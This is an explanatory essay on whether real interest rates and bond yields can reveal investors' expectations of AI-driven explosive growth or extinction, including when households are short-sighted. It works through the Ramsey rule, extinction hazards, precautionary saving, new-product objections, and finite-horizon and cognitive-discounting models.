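# Can asset prices forecast explosive growth or catastrophe when households do not look ahead?

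## Saving, interest rates and foresight: the background

Some bonds make payments ten, twenty or thirty years from now. Economists use their prices to infer what investors expect, such as how fast the economy will grow or how much the cost of living will rise. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this method to artificial intelligence. They argued that long-term interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to bring very fast growth or to wipe out humanity, because in both cases people have little reason to save. This argument assumes that somebody is looking that far ahead, but many households are not. Whether bond prices can still reflect a forecast depends on how interest rates are determined.

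### Real rates, yields and inflation-linked bonds

The interest rate that a bank quotes is a nominal rate, which measures the return in dollars. A saver who lends $100 for a year at 5% gets $105 back, but if prices rise by 2% over that year, the $105 buys only about 3% more than the $100 bought at the start. That 3% is the real interest rate, written r, which is the nominal rate minus expected inflation. The definition uses expected inflation because the lender and borrower agree on the rate before they know how prices will change.

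A bond is a loan that its owner can sell. Its promised payments are fixed, but its price changes from day to day. Its yield is the annual return from buying it today and holding it until the borrower repays. For a bond that makes one payment after h years, the yield is (payment ÷ price)^(1/h) − 1, so the yield rises when the price falls. A bond that pays $100 in ten years yields 5% if it sells for $61.39 and 6% if it sells for $55.84.

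The yield on an inflation-linked bond is close to a real interest rate because the bond's payments adjust for inflation. The United States has sold such bonds, called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), since 1997. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the principal rises and falls with the Consumer Price Index, the interest rate on that principal stays fixed, and at maturity the holder gets the adjusted principal or the original amount, whichever is greater. A $1,000 bond with a 2% rate pays $20 a year at first. Once prices have risen 10%, the principal is $1,100 and the yearly interest is $22. On November 16, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), the ten-year real yield was 2.92% and the ordinary ten-year yield was 5.12%. The gap of 2.2 percentage points is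 a rough measure of the inflation that investors expect.

The alternative is to subtract an estimate of expected inflation from an ordinary yield, but the estimate can be badly off. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give the example of September 2023, when US prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year. A simple statistical model would have projected another 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A one-point error is serious when the real rate is only two or three percent. Inflation-linked yields are also distorted, because the bonds are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasuries, the floor under their principal has some value, and part of the yield compensates investors for bearing risk. Chow and his co-authors, who list these distortions, judge them smaller than the errors in estimated inflation.

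The interest rate settles where the amount some people want to lend equals the amount others want to borrow. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview, Halperin compares savings to apples because a smaller supply of either raises its price, which for savings is the interest rate. When people would rather spend now than save, they sell their bonds or stop buying new ones, and bond prices fall until the higher yield attracts enough lenders. More borrowing also raises the rate. Halperin mentions a bond of about $27 billion from Meta, one of the companies borrowing heavily to build data centers, and thinks such borrowing is probably raising rates already.

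### Why a ten-year yield contains a forecast

Someone saving for ten years can buy a ten-year bond, or buy a one-year bond and reinvest the proceeds every year. If investors come to expect that yearly reinvestment will pay better, they sell ten-year bonds until the yield on those bonds catches up. A long-term yield is therefore roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the life of the bond, plus a term premium that rewards them for the risks of tying money up. The FRED Blog's *The term premium* defines that premium as the difference between what an investor expects to earn from holding the long bond and from rolling over short ones.

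Suppose that investors expect short-term real rates of 2% for nine years and 12% in the tenth, when they expect a boom. Ignoring the term premium, the ten-year yield is (9 × 2 + 12) ÷ 10, or 3%. The expected boom raises the yield by one percentage point nine years before it begins, even though today's short-term rate has not changed. This requires bond traders to foresee the boom, but households need not have changed their spending. Economists who build models this way assume "forward-looking asset prices", meaning that bond markets correctly anticipate future short-term rates even if households do not.

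Expectations about distant years do seem to affect actual yields. Covitz and Engstrom (2026), in *Old risks reemerge in an era of Fed credibility*, find that changes in the forward rate for the tenth year can account for more than 80% of the variation in annual changes in the ten-year Treasury yield over the past 50 years. This forward rate is the rate that today's bond prices imply for a one-year loan starting nine years from now. The finding is weaker evidence of foresight than it may sound, because a forward rate also includes a risk premium, which can change even when expectations don't.

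The split between expectations and premium is an estimate. For November 19, 2026, the San Francisco Fed's *Treasury Yield Premiums* divides a ten-year nominal yield of 5.04% into an average expected short-term rate of 3.72% and a term premium of 1.31% (the figures are rounded). Reading the whole 5.04% as a forecast of short-term rates would therefore overstate the expected rate by more than a percentage point. Changes in the premium can also move yields a lot. Between September 2024 and January 2025, the ten-year yield rose from 3.65% to 4.79% while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was cutting short-term rates. Over about the same months, the premium rose from 0.05% to above 0.8%, according to estimates cited by the FRED Blog.

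Different statistical models can produce opposite explanations for the same change in yields. Under standard methods, much of the long fall in Treasury yields since the 1980s comes from a shrinking term premium. Kiley (2024), in *Why Have Long-term Treasury Yields Fallen Since the 1980s?*, used only the information available at each date and found that the premium had fluctuated within a stable range while expected short-term rates fell. Inferring a growth forecast from a bond yield requires choosing between such explanations, at least when the yield has moved only slightly.

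### Impatience, present bias and limited foresight

Economists say that people "discount the future" when later events count for less in their decisions. The phrase covers several habits that affect interest rates in different ways.

Impatience means caring less about later well-being merely because it is later. The rate of time preference, ρ, measures this impatience. At a ρ of 3% a year, well-being ten years from now gets about 74% of the weight of well-being today, and thirty years from now about 41%. Because the weights shrink at a constant rate, an impatient person can make a plan and still agree with it years later.

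Present bias is an extra weight on today, beyond any steady impatience. A person with this bias may prefer $100 now to $110 next month, but prefer $110 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve. Once the twelve months have passed, they would rather take the $100 than wait another month for the $110. Such a person intends to start saving next year, puts it off when next year arrives, and later regrets the delay.

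Limited foresight restricts which events a household considers at all. The household plans over some number of periods, its planning horizon, and assumes that conditions after that will continue much as they always have. It does not consider events beyond the horizon, even those it would care about greatly if it did. Household myopia is the failure to foresee or act on events beyond a short horizon.

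If reliable news arrived that everyone's income would double in ten years, an impatient household would save less and spend more now because it expected to be richer later. A present-biased household would do the same, probably to a greater extent. A household with a five-year planning horizon would change nothing until the boom was five years away. News of an extinction in ten years would divide them in the same way, and the household with the five-year horizon would keep paying into its pension. Of these three habits, only limited foresight stops a household from reacting to news about the distant future.

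A household that has been impatient for long enough may have no savings left and no more credit. It then cannot spend more today whatever news it hears, even if it has excellent foresight. A household that has thought hard about the distant future and concluded that nothing unusual will happen behaves exactly as a myopic one does, so data on saving alone cannot distinguish the two.

The term "discounting" often also covers the risk of death. In their original forum post on AI and interest rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use "time discounting" for both the preference for the present and the probability of death. Combining them is convenient in a formula because both make people save less. But impatience can stay the same for a lifetime, whereas people learn about the risk of extinction, and a myopic household can miss it. It is clearer to use ρ for impatience alone and a separate symbol,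 λ, for the extinction hazard, which is the yearly probability that humanity ends given that it has survived so far.

### Explosive growth, extinction and disasters that people survive

Chow and his co-authors consider two versions of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. AI is "aligned" if it pursues goals that match human values, and they define aligned transformative AI as technology that causes world output to grow by more than 30% a year. They define unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction.

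An economy growing 30% a year doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with more than twenty-three years at 3%. The 30% threshold is deliberately extreme, so AI could matter a great deal and still fall well short of it. Halperin said in the Mercatus interview that 5% growth in the United States would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. Bond yields are better suited to ruling out 30% growth than to distinguishing 2% from 4%.

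The risk of extinction raises interest rates, whereas the risk of a catastrophe that leaves survivors can lower them. A saver who has no impatience and expects to consume as much next year as now will pay one unit for a bond that pays one unit of consumption next year, so the real rate is zero. If there is a 10% chance of extinction, the bond is worth only 0.9 units and yields about 11%, because the payment is worthless if nobody is alive to spend it. Suppose instead that the 10% chance is of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption but leaves the bond intact. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption about preferences, an extra unit is worth twice as much to a person who consumes half as much. The bond is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2, or 1.1 units, and its yield falls to about −9% because people want savings for a disaster they might survive.

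The weights in this example (one in ordinary times, zero after extinction, two in the disaster) are values of the stochastic discount factor, which is the weight the market puts today on one unit of consumption in each possible future. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also distinguish disasters in which assets go on paying from an extinction after which the weight is zero. They add that the weight could also be zero in an economy so abundant that everyone can consume without limit. Utopia and extinction can therefore have the same effect on a bond price, and we could not tell from a high yield which of them investors had in mind.

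Forecasts about AI do not always separate extinction from catastrophes that people survive. A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Chow and his co-authors cite, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 10%. People who had lost control of their future but were still alive might have a use for savings, if borrowers still repaid them. The effect on interest rates is much less clear in that case than for extinction, so the survey figure cannot simply be used as λ in a formula.

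### From a forum post to a working paper

The argument first appeared in *AGI and the EMH* (Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, 2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on January 10, 2023. The title refers to artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, the view that market prices already reflect the available information. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow started from the Ramsey rule, a textbook formula that ties the real interest rate to time discounting and expected growth. The US 30-year real rate had ended 2022 at 1.6%, and the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in the autumn of 2021. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years or markets were making an enormous mistake, easily worth a trillion dollars in the US Treasury market alone.

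The November 2023 paper added new evidence on growth and real interest rates and checked whether the result held in a range of economic models. It discusses myopic consumers in only three sentences. According to that passage, interest rates do not respond to an approaching boom or extinction if everyone in the economy is fully myopic. If consumers are fully myopic but financial markets can foresee these events, the markets still price them in. The passage cites in support a 2022 model by Stéphane Dupraz, Hervé Le Bihan and Julien Matheron, in which households are short-sighted and financial markets are not.

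The paper had its present title, "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates", by January 2025, when the economics blog Marginal Revolution discussed it in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). It was revised again in June 2026. Andrews and Farboodi, who cite the paper, report that its appendix lists myopic consumers among the reasons why growth expectations could rise while real yields stay flat or fall. In the 2023 passage, by contrast, myopic consumers were no obstacle as long as markets were forward-looking. The two statements can both be true, since they may assume different amounts of foresight among bond traders. But a trader who foresees a boom still has to forecast interest rates in a world full of households that do not foresee it, and those households do much of the saving, so it is unclear whose foresight a price reflects.

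## How expected growth and extinction raise interest rates when everyone looks ahead

In the benchmark case, households know as well as bond traders do how likely a boom or an extinction is, and anyone can borrow or lend at the market rate. The interest rate then follows from each household's choice between spending a little more today and lending that money for a year.

### From one saver's choice to the Ramsey rule

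Suppose a household consumes C₀ this year and will consume C₁ next year. Its marginal utility, u′(C), is the extra well-being it gets from one more unit of consumption. Marginal utility falls as consumption rises, since a first winter coat matters more than a fifth. Lending one unit costs the household u′(C₀) today. Next year it gets back 1 + r units, each worth u′(C₁). Seen from today, that repayment counts for somewhat less. Impatience multiplies it by a factor β slightly below one, and the risk of not being alive to spend it multiplies it by s, the probability of surviving the year. The household lends more as long as the repayment is worth more than the sacrifice, and stops when the two are equal:

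u′(C₀) = β × s × (1 + r) × E[u′(C₁)]

E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. Economists call this condition the Euler equation. Dividing both sides by u′(C₀) shows that 1 + r times the average stochastic discount factor equals 1, so that average is the price of a bond that pays one unit next year.

So far, one household has taken the interest rate as given. To see how the rate moves, suppose everyone learns that next year's harvest will be twice as large. They all want to borrow so they can eat more now, but this year's grain is fixed and every borrower needs a lender. The rate rises until people are content to eat only what is available this year. Chow and colleagues also simplify by holding the path of consumption fixed. If people can also consume more today by investing less, the path changes, and the Euler equation relates the rate to the new path.

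Getting a number out of the equation requires an assumption about how fast marginal utility falls. The usual one is that each 1% of extra consumption lowers it by 1/σ percent, where σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, or how readily people shift spending between dates when the interest rate changes. Logarithmic utility is the case in which σ = 1. When consumption grows at a rate g, marginal utility falls by about g/σ a year. A lender needs that much interest to make up for being richer when the repayment arrives, plus ρ to make up for impatience. Leaving aside the risk of death, this gives the Ramsey rule:

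r = ρ + g/σ

The rule is named after Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a nation ought to save. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, his paper had become the natural starting point for the welfare economics of the long run by the early 1960s. Asset pricing instead uses the same mathematics to describe the interest rate that savers will accept.

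Chow and colleagues give an example in which σ is 1 and ρ is 1%. Growth of 1% a year then produces a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% produces a rate of 31%. In the data on inflation-linked bonds they collected for their forum post, real rates had never gone above 5%.

The result depends heavily on σ, which economists usually put somewhere between 0.2 and 2. A rise in growth from 2% to 3% adds half a percentage point to the rate if σ is 2, and five points if σ is 0.2. That range is too wide for anyone to translate a modest change in yields into a growth forecast with confidence. But a certain jump from 1% to 30% growth adds 14.5 points even at σ = 2, and nobody could overlook that. (Readers who look up the forum post will find the rule written as r = ρ + σg, because σ there stands for the inverse of the elasticity.)

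### Adding the risk of extinction

The survival probability s brings in extinction. If the extinction hazard λ is 1% a year, a lender has a 99% chance of being around to spend the repayment and needs about one percentage point more interest to compensate. The rule becomes:

r = ρ + λ + g/σ

A hazard of 1% a year adds up to a 26% chance of extinction within thirty years, so even one extra percentage point of interest can reflect a large risk. For large hazards, −ln(1 − λ) replaces λ in the formula. With growth at 1%, a hazard of about 25% a year would produce the same 31% interest rate as explosive growth.

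Unlike growth, λ enters the rule without σ, because how readily people shift spending between dates makes no difference to a repayment that nobody will be alive to receive. Ordinary mortality affects saving less than the risk of extinction does, because people who expect to die may still save for their children, whereas extinction would kill the children too. Halperin made this qualification in the Mercatus Center interview, where he said that expecting to die removes the reason to save if you don't want to leave a bequest.

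For a bond that runs many years, g and λ are averages over its life. Suppose growth will be 1% for twenty years and 30% for the following ten. The average is 10.7%, and with σ = 1 and ρ = 1% the thirty-year yield is 11.7%. Steady growth of 10.7% over the thirty years would produce the same yield. As Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out in the forum post, it therefore doesn't matter whether AI speeds up growth gradually or all at once, as long as consumption ends up high before the bond matures. To learn when investors expect the boom, one has to compare bonds of different lengths. When the host of the Mercatus interview asked whether the eventual cold death of the universe should already be raising interest rates, Halperin answered that it would, but only on loans that run that long.

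### Why uncertainty lowers the rate

Suppose that a household has logarithmic utility and no impatience, and that its consumption next year will either double or halve, with equal probability. An extra unit of consumption would be worth half as much as today if consumption doubles and twice as much if it halves, which averages 1.25. The household would therefore pay 1.25 units today for a bond that returns one unit next year, so the interest rate is −20% even though expected consumption growth is 25%. It accepts a certain loss because the bond still pays if consumption halves, when the household would need the money most. Economists call this precautionary saving.

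If growth follows a bell curve, the effect takes a simple form, which Chow and colleagues include in their paper. Here g is the mean growth rate and Var is its variance:

r = ρ + λ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

In normal times the last term is tiny. If the standard deviation of growth is two percentage points and σ is 1, the term lowers the rate by 0.02 points. With a standard deviation of twenty points, it lowers the rate by two points, or by eight if σ is 0.5. News about AI that made the future much harder to predict could therefore push yields down even while the average growth forecast went up. But at σ = 1, the standard deviation would have to reach about 76 percentage points to cancel the effect of a rise in mean growth from 1% to 30%.

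### Disasters with survivors and disasters without

Precautionary saving also explains why a disaster that people survive pushes safe interest rates down, whereas extinction, which leaves no one to use the savings, pushes them up. The more the survivors would lose, the further rates fall. For example, a household with logarithmic utility and no impatience might expect constant consumption apart from a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would halve its consumption, the safe rate is about −1%. If it would destroy nine tenths of its consumption, the rate is about −8%.

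Many imaginable catastrophes fall between these cases. Suppose one kills half the population and halves the consumption of every survivor. A lender who cares only about their own consumption has a 50% chance of living to be repaid, but the repayment would be worth twice as much to them if they survived. These effects cancel, so the danger does not change the interest rate. Yields could therefore show no sign of such an event even if bond investors greatly feared it.

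The bond also protects investors only if it keeps its value after the catastrophe. If they think the government would default or inflate its debts away, they will pay less for the bond.

Andrews and Farboodi describe a way to separate fear of extinction from other fears by comparing two assets that pay on the same date, such as an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one. A higher chance of extinction before that date lowers both prices in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. A higher chance of an abundance so great that nobody wants another unit of anything has the same effect. If the ratio changes, investors must have changed their minds about futures in which money still has value. They may also have changed their minds about extinction, but we can't tell that from the ratio.

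### When the boom or the extinction may never come

The interest rate would be 31% if everyone were certain of explosive growth. Real investors can only assign it a probability, which changes the rate much more than one might expect.

The following calculation does not come from Chow and his co-authors, though it uses the same Euler equation. Suppose that there is a probability p of either extreme, explosive growth or extinction, within the T years that a bond has to run. Let B be the price the bond would have if neither could happen. With probability 1 − p neither does happen, and if those ordinary futures look the same as before, they contribute (1 − p) × B to the price. The extreme futures contribute something between very little and nothing, but they cannot contribute less than nothing. The price is therefore at least (1 − p) × B, and the yield can rise by at most

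−ln(1 − p)/T

With p = 20% and T = 30, the most that the thirty-year yield can rise is 0.74 percentage points.

| Probability of either extreme before the bond matures | Largest rise in a ten-year yield (percentage points) | Largest rise in a thirty-year yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 2.31 |
| 90% | 23.03 | 7.68 |

Extinction produces the full rise in the yield because it makes the bond worthless. A boom raises the yield almost as much. Ten years of 30% growth multiply consumption by nearly fourteen, so under logarithmic utility an extra unit of consumption is then worth about a fourteenth as much as before. A 20% chance of a boom that begins ten years before the bond matures, with 2% growth otherwise, raises the yield by 0.67 percentage points.

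The rises are small because a bond's price is an average over possible futures, and the futures without the event account for nearly all of it. A bond that pays $100 in thirty years is worth $41.20 today at a yield of 3%, but only three cents at 31%, the yield in the high-growth world. If that world has a 20% chance of occurring, the bond is worth about $33, a yield of roughly 3.8%. Someone who averaged the two yields instead would expect 8.6%, and would wrongly conclude from a yield of 3.8% that investors had hardly considered the possibility of high growth.

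Inferring probabilities from yields magnifies any error. If the prospect of an extreme event has raised the thirty-year yield by one percentage point, investors must give that event a probability of at least 26%, but this inference fails if something else raised the yield. If the thirty-year term premium rose by as much as the ten-year premium did around the end of 2024, the rise could be mistaken for a 20% chance of extinction, and a fall of that size could hide one. Raising the probability from 5% to 15% adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the yield, which is well within the range over which statistical models' estimates of the term premium differ.

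A low yield may also be weaker evidence of a low probability than it appears from the table, which shows only the most that yields can rise for a given probability. To infer a low probability from a low yield, we must assume that the event would make the bond nearly worthless and that nothing else is lowering the yield. Suppose investors see a 20% chance of extinction within thirty years and another 20% chance that consumption ends up at half its expected level, which is slightly worse than three decades of no growth when they had expected 2% a year. Under logarithmic utility, the effects of these two risks on the yield cancel exactly.

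In the forum post, Chow and colleagues simulated this kind of uncertainty with σ = 1 and ρ = 1%. They took the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving from a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. It starts at 2% and rises to 4%, which gives about a 63% chance of arrival within thirty years. If transformative AI arrived, there was a 15% chance of extinction, and otherwise growth jumped from 1.8% to 30%. The thirty-year real rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. Under the formula above, a 63% probability can raise the rate by at most about 3.3 points, so their rise of 3.1 points is close to the maximum. Scaling the forecast down to a 20% chance by 2043 reduced the rise to 1.1 points, and scaling it to 10% reduced the rise to half a point.

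The split between extinction and growth hardly affected the rate. Raising the share of arrivals that ended in extinction from none to all increased it only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Adding a 20% chance that the economy would stagnate by 2053 had a larger effect, cutting the rise to 2.1 percentage points.

Their largest increases came from short timelines. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years raised the thirty-year rate by 13 percentage points, and a 50% chance within ten years raised it by 6.5. Both simulations assume that the same yearly chance continues after those periods, so the total probability by year thirty is about 98% in the five-year case and 88% in the ten-year case. Someone who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI in the next decade and no chance afterward should expect the thirty-year yield to rise by no more than 2.3 points. The ten-year yield could rise by nearly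 seven, so the ten-year bond is the better test for people who hold that view.

### What other models change

The Euler equation above describes a household that can borrow freely, dies only if there is an extinction, and has a simple utility function. None of these features is realistic, and Chow and colleagues go through the main alternatives.

Many people cannot borrow against a boom even if they foresee it. In a model by the economist Iván Werning, no household can borrow, and the household that most wants to save determines the price of bonds. That household worries about losing its income, so it accepts a lower rate than the Ramsey rule implies. The reduction is constant, so each extra point of growth still adds 1/σ to the rate. If personal incomes rise and fall with the whole economy, the effect of growth also depends on how strongly the saver's income follows everyone else's. An increase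 in future consumption still raises the rate if everything else stays the same, but other things might change if the boom went mostly to other people. In a model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

Finite lives make less difference. If people live for two periods, save when young and spend when old, and have logarithmic utility, the rate is ρ + g plus a constant that depends on population growth and on capital's share of income. They care about growth over their own lifetimes, and that is enough to make the rate rise with it one for one. (Models with overlapping generations can have more than one equilibrium unless the economist adds further assumptions, so this is a result about a simple version.)

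In the usual utility function, a single number sets both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven spending over time. Recursive preferences let the two differ. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, suitably defined, still determines how growth affects the interest rate. In all of these models, a greater risk of death raises the interest rate.

### When growth does not make money less valuable

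Growth enters the Euler equation only through marginal utility. If people value an extra unit of consumption as much when they are richer as they did before, they have no reason to save less, and growth does not change the interest rate.

This could happen if people care about status. In the extreme case that Chow and colleagues describe, well-being depends only on the difference between a household's consumption and the average. Growth that raises everyone's consumption equally leaves that difference unchanged, so an extra unit of consumption is worth as much as before and the Ramsey rule becomes r = ρ + λ. Expected explosive growth would then have no effect on bond yields, while extinction risk would still raise them. Economists call such preferences external habit, because people get used to what others consume. If people get used only to their own past consumption, the rate rises with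 growth.

Few people care only about status. Suppose that comparison with others cancels four fifths of the usual fall in marginal utility. With σ = 1, growth of 30% still adds six percentage points to the rate, which is easy to notice, but a rise in growth from 2% to 3% adds only a fifth of a point. Status concerns therefore make it much harder to detect ordinary changes in growth from bond yields, but explosive growth would still be visible unless people cared about almost nothing except status.

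New products are a more serious problem. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. However many horses its members own, they cannot live as well as a middle-class person today, because the goods that improve modern life do not exist yet. Well-being from a fixed set of goods has a ceiling, and new goods raise that ceiling. In their slides *When GDP Misleads* (2026), Trammell and Jones give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who died enormously rich of an infection in 1836.

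In Trammell's model, people spread their spending over the range of available products, and marginal utility depends on how much they consume of each. If consumption and the number of products both double, consumption per product is the same as before, and so is the value of an extra unit. Write n for the growth rate of the product range. The Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + λ + (g − n)/σ

Consumption growth of 30% a year therefore has no effect on the interest rate if the product range also grows by 30% a year, and the rate falls if the range grows faster than consumption. A product counts towards n only if people cannot easily replace it with more of something older. Trammell gives the example of a loaf of bread twice the size of the old one, which does not count because people could already buy two loaves.

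The σ in this formula describes how fast marginal utility falls when the range of products stays the same. Economists who estimate σ from past interest rates with the ordinary Ramsey rule use data from a period when new products kept appearing, so their estimates already include some of the effect of new products. New products therefore undermine the forecast from yields only to the extent that AI creates more of them per unit of growth than past technology did.

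Trammell sees some support for the idea in how people invest. They hold bonds although stocks have paid much more, which suggests that an extra dollar quickly loses value to them as they get richer. But they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer anyway, which suggests that an extra dollar loses little value. Both behaviors make sense if an extra dollar loses value quickly at any one time but new products restore some of that value later. Trammell acknowledges that preferences based on habit or status could produce the same pattern, so the evidence does not show that new products are the explanation.

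Nicholas Decker used this point to object directly to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen's blog. He argues that economic growth includes both getting more for the same resources and becoming able to consume things that did not exist before. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and far better. If AI mainly makes goods better while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now. People would then want to save more, so falling interest rates could signal that AGI is coming. Cowen himself seems to expect the opposite, since he predicted in a newspaper column that AI would raise real rates for a considerable period.

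In *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Halperin called the objection one of the two or three best arguments against his thesis. He replied that growth and real interest rates have moved together across some sixty countries, even though new goods kept appearing. He also said that people living through a 30% boom would be rich enough to buy the new goods without having saved for them. He conceded that AI might favour new products more than past technology did, and that he knew of no definitive work on how much past growth came from new products rather than more of the old ones.

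A commenter on the forum post *AGI Cannot Be Predicted from Real Interest Rates* similarly judged that new goods have historically slowed the fall in marginal utility but not reversed it. On this view, a low interest rate is still evidence that most investors do not expect AGI soon, although nobody can read their beliefs directly from it.

The historical reply is good evidence about ordinary growth, but it doesn't show whether AI would be different. The argument that people will be rich enough anyway is incomplete, because people who can afford something may still have a use for more money. Life extension, which both Halperin and the forum commenters discuss, is an example. If a single affordable treatment added a century to everyone's life, people who expected a boom could spend freely now and buy the treatment later, and an extra dollar after that would be worth little. But if each additional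 decade of life cost more than the last, even very rich people would have a use for another dollar, and it would make sense to start saving for it today.

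## Models with short-sighted households and forward-looking bond markets

To follow the Euler equation, a household has to predict what it will spend next year, which depends on its prospects for the year after, and so on. Taken literally, the benchmark requires everyone to plan over an infinite future. Economists who study monetary policy have built models in which households don't plan that far ahead. In one of them, nobody looks far ahead. In another, households are just as short-sighted but the bond market is forward-looking, and news about distant interest rates has a much larger effect on what people spend today than in the first.

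### Planning a few moves ahead

The economist Michael Woodford presented the first of these models in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite* (2018; journal version 2019). He took the idea from programs that play chess and Go. Such a program searches through possible sequences of moves and replies. It cannot follow every sequence to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached, using a rule learned from many earlier games. The rule is faster than the search but cruder, because it considers a few general features of a position rather than every piece on the board.

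Woodford's households treat their budgets in the same way. A household with a planning horizon of h periods chooses its spending for the current period and the next h periods so as to maximize the expected value of

u(C₀) + β·u(C₁) + … + β^h·u(Cₕ) + β^(h+1)·v(B)

Here u is the well-being from consumption, β is the discount factor for impatience, and B is the wealth left when the horizon ends. The function v gives the value the household places on entering the following period with wealth B.

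Within its horizon, the household knows how likely each shock is, understands how the central bank sets interest rates, and correctly works out what both will do to prices and incomes. For everything after that, it relies on v, which it learned while the economy was stable. In the basic version, v(B) is the well-being of someone who earns a normal income forever and spends the interest on B.

A household's income depends on what other people spend, so it has to predict their behavior. Woodford assumes that a household looking four periods ahead expects everyone else to look only three periods ahead in the next period, two in the one after, and so on. If it expected them to keep looking four periods ahead, it would have to work out what they will see in period five, which is beyond its own horizon. When the next period arrives, the household can see one period further than before and revises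 its plan, which it had not expected to do.

In an extension of the model, the household also updates its scoring rule v each period, moving it part of the way toward the value calculated from its latest plan. So a lasting change in the economy eventually alters the household's behavior. But this learning gives no early warning, because the household starts to adjust v to the change only once the change has come within its planning horizon.

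### How distant news fades

People differ in how far they look ahead. Woodford considers a convenient case in which a share (1 − φ)φ^h of households has a horizon of h periods, where φ is the foresight parameter (ρ in Woodford's notation). The average horizon is φ/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.8, 20% of households consider only the current period, 16% look one period ahead, 12.8% look two periods ahead, and the average horizon is four periods.

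Adding up the spending of all these households gives a demand equation. Let y be output, i the short-term nominal interest rate and π inflation, each measured as a deviation from its normal level. All output is consumed in this model, so y also measures consumption. Leaving out shocks to demand, the equation is

yₜ = φ·E[yₜ₊₁] − σ(iₜ − φ·E[πₜ₊₁])

When φ = 1, this approximates the Euler equation. A lower φ shrinks both terms that refer to the future.

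The same equation holds next period, so yₜ₊₁ depends on φ times yₜ₊₂, and so on. If inflation stays at its normal level, substituting forward gives

yₜ = −σ(iₜ + φ·E[iₜ₊₁] + φ²·E[iₜ₊₂] + …)

An interest rate k periods ahead therefore has a weight of φ^k in today's spending. That weight is also the share of households whose horizon reaches at least k periods. With φ = 0.8, about 41% of households take account of news about events four periods ahead, 11% do so for events ten periods ahead, and 1.2% for events twenty periods ahead. News about distant events has little effect on total spending because few households take account of it.

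### Cognitive discounting and present bias

Xavier Gabaix arrived at almost the same equation by assuming what he calls cognitive discounting. His households plan over an infinite future, but they expect it to stay too close to normal, and their error grows the further ahead they look. Suppose everyone's income will rise by $100 in twenty periods, and the discounting factor is again 0.8. In Gabaix's model, every household expects a rise of about $1. In Woodford's, about 1% of households expect the full $100 and the others expect nothing. Total spending is the same in both models if it is proportional to what people expect. Bond prices might still differ, because a few people who foresee the full rise have a strong reason to trade on it, while people who all expect a trivial rise do not. Woodford adds that the two approaches give importantly different answers about a promise to hold interest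 rates fixed.

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows that present bias, a failure of self-control, can be hard to distinguish from a failure of foresight by observing behavior. In its model, people are perfectly patient, but their estimates of how good an event will be get noisier the further away it is, so they sensibly rely more on what such events are usually like. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, they act as if an event t periods away had a weight of 1/(1 + αt), where α is the variance of the noise for a one-period delay divided by the variance of how good such events turn out to be. With α = 0.1, an event ten periods away gets half its proper weight.

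People with poor foresight reverse their choices as the date approaches, just as present-biased people do, but they do not want to restrict their own future choices. Someone who knows that they lack self-control may want a savings account that blocks early withdrawals, but a forecast would help someone with poor foresight more. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that people discount less in areas where they have experience. That is one reason to expect a professional bond trader to look further ahead than a household does, at least about bonds.

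Economists have generally thought that present bias matters little for the extra return investors demand on risky assets. A constant bias reduces the value of all future payments by the same proportion, so it does not make risky payments cheaper relative to safe ones. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Present Bias and Discount Rate Risk*, Lochstoer, Lundeby and Tancheva (2025) let the bias vary over time. They used about ten years of data from a New York Fed survey in which people forecast the growth of their own spending and later report the actual growth. On average, spending grew about two percentage points a year faster than people had forecast. For the people most susceptible to the bias, who tended to have less education and lower incomes, the average error was about six points, and it ranged from two to ten depending on how stressful economic conditions were.

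In the model that Lochstoer and colleagues build on this evidence, each investor believes she may gain self-control next period, although nobody ever does. When all investors become less hopeful about this, they expect to stay impatient for longer and put a lower value on future payments, so asset prices fall even though total consumption has not changed. Each investor also believes that if she gains self-control, she will spend a fixed share of her wealth, so she expects that a fall in prices would then reduce her consumption. She therefore demands a higher return for holding assets that carry this risk. The effect is large even if such investors own only a small part of total wealth.

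Yields could therefore move without any news about growth, which makes it harder to infer forecasts from them. But these investors are mistaken only about themselves. They understand other people's bias and forecast the economy as a whole correctly, so unlike households with short planning horizons, they would react immediately to news of a boom twenty years away.

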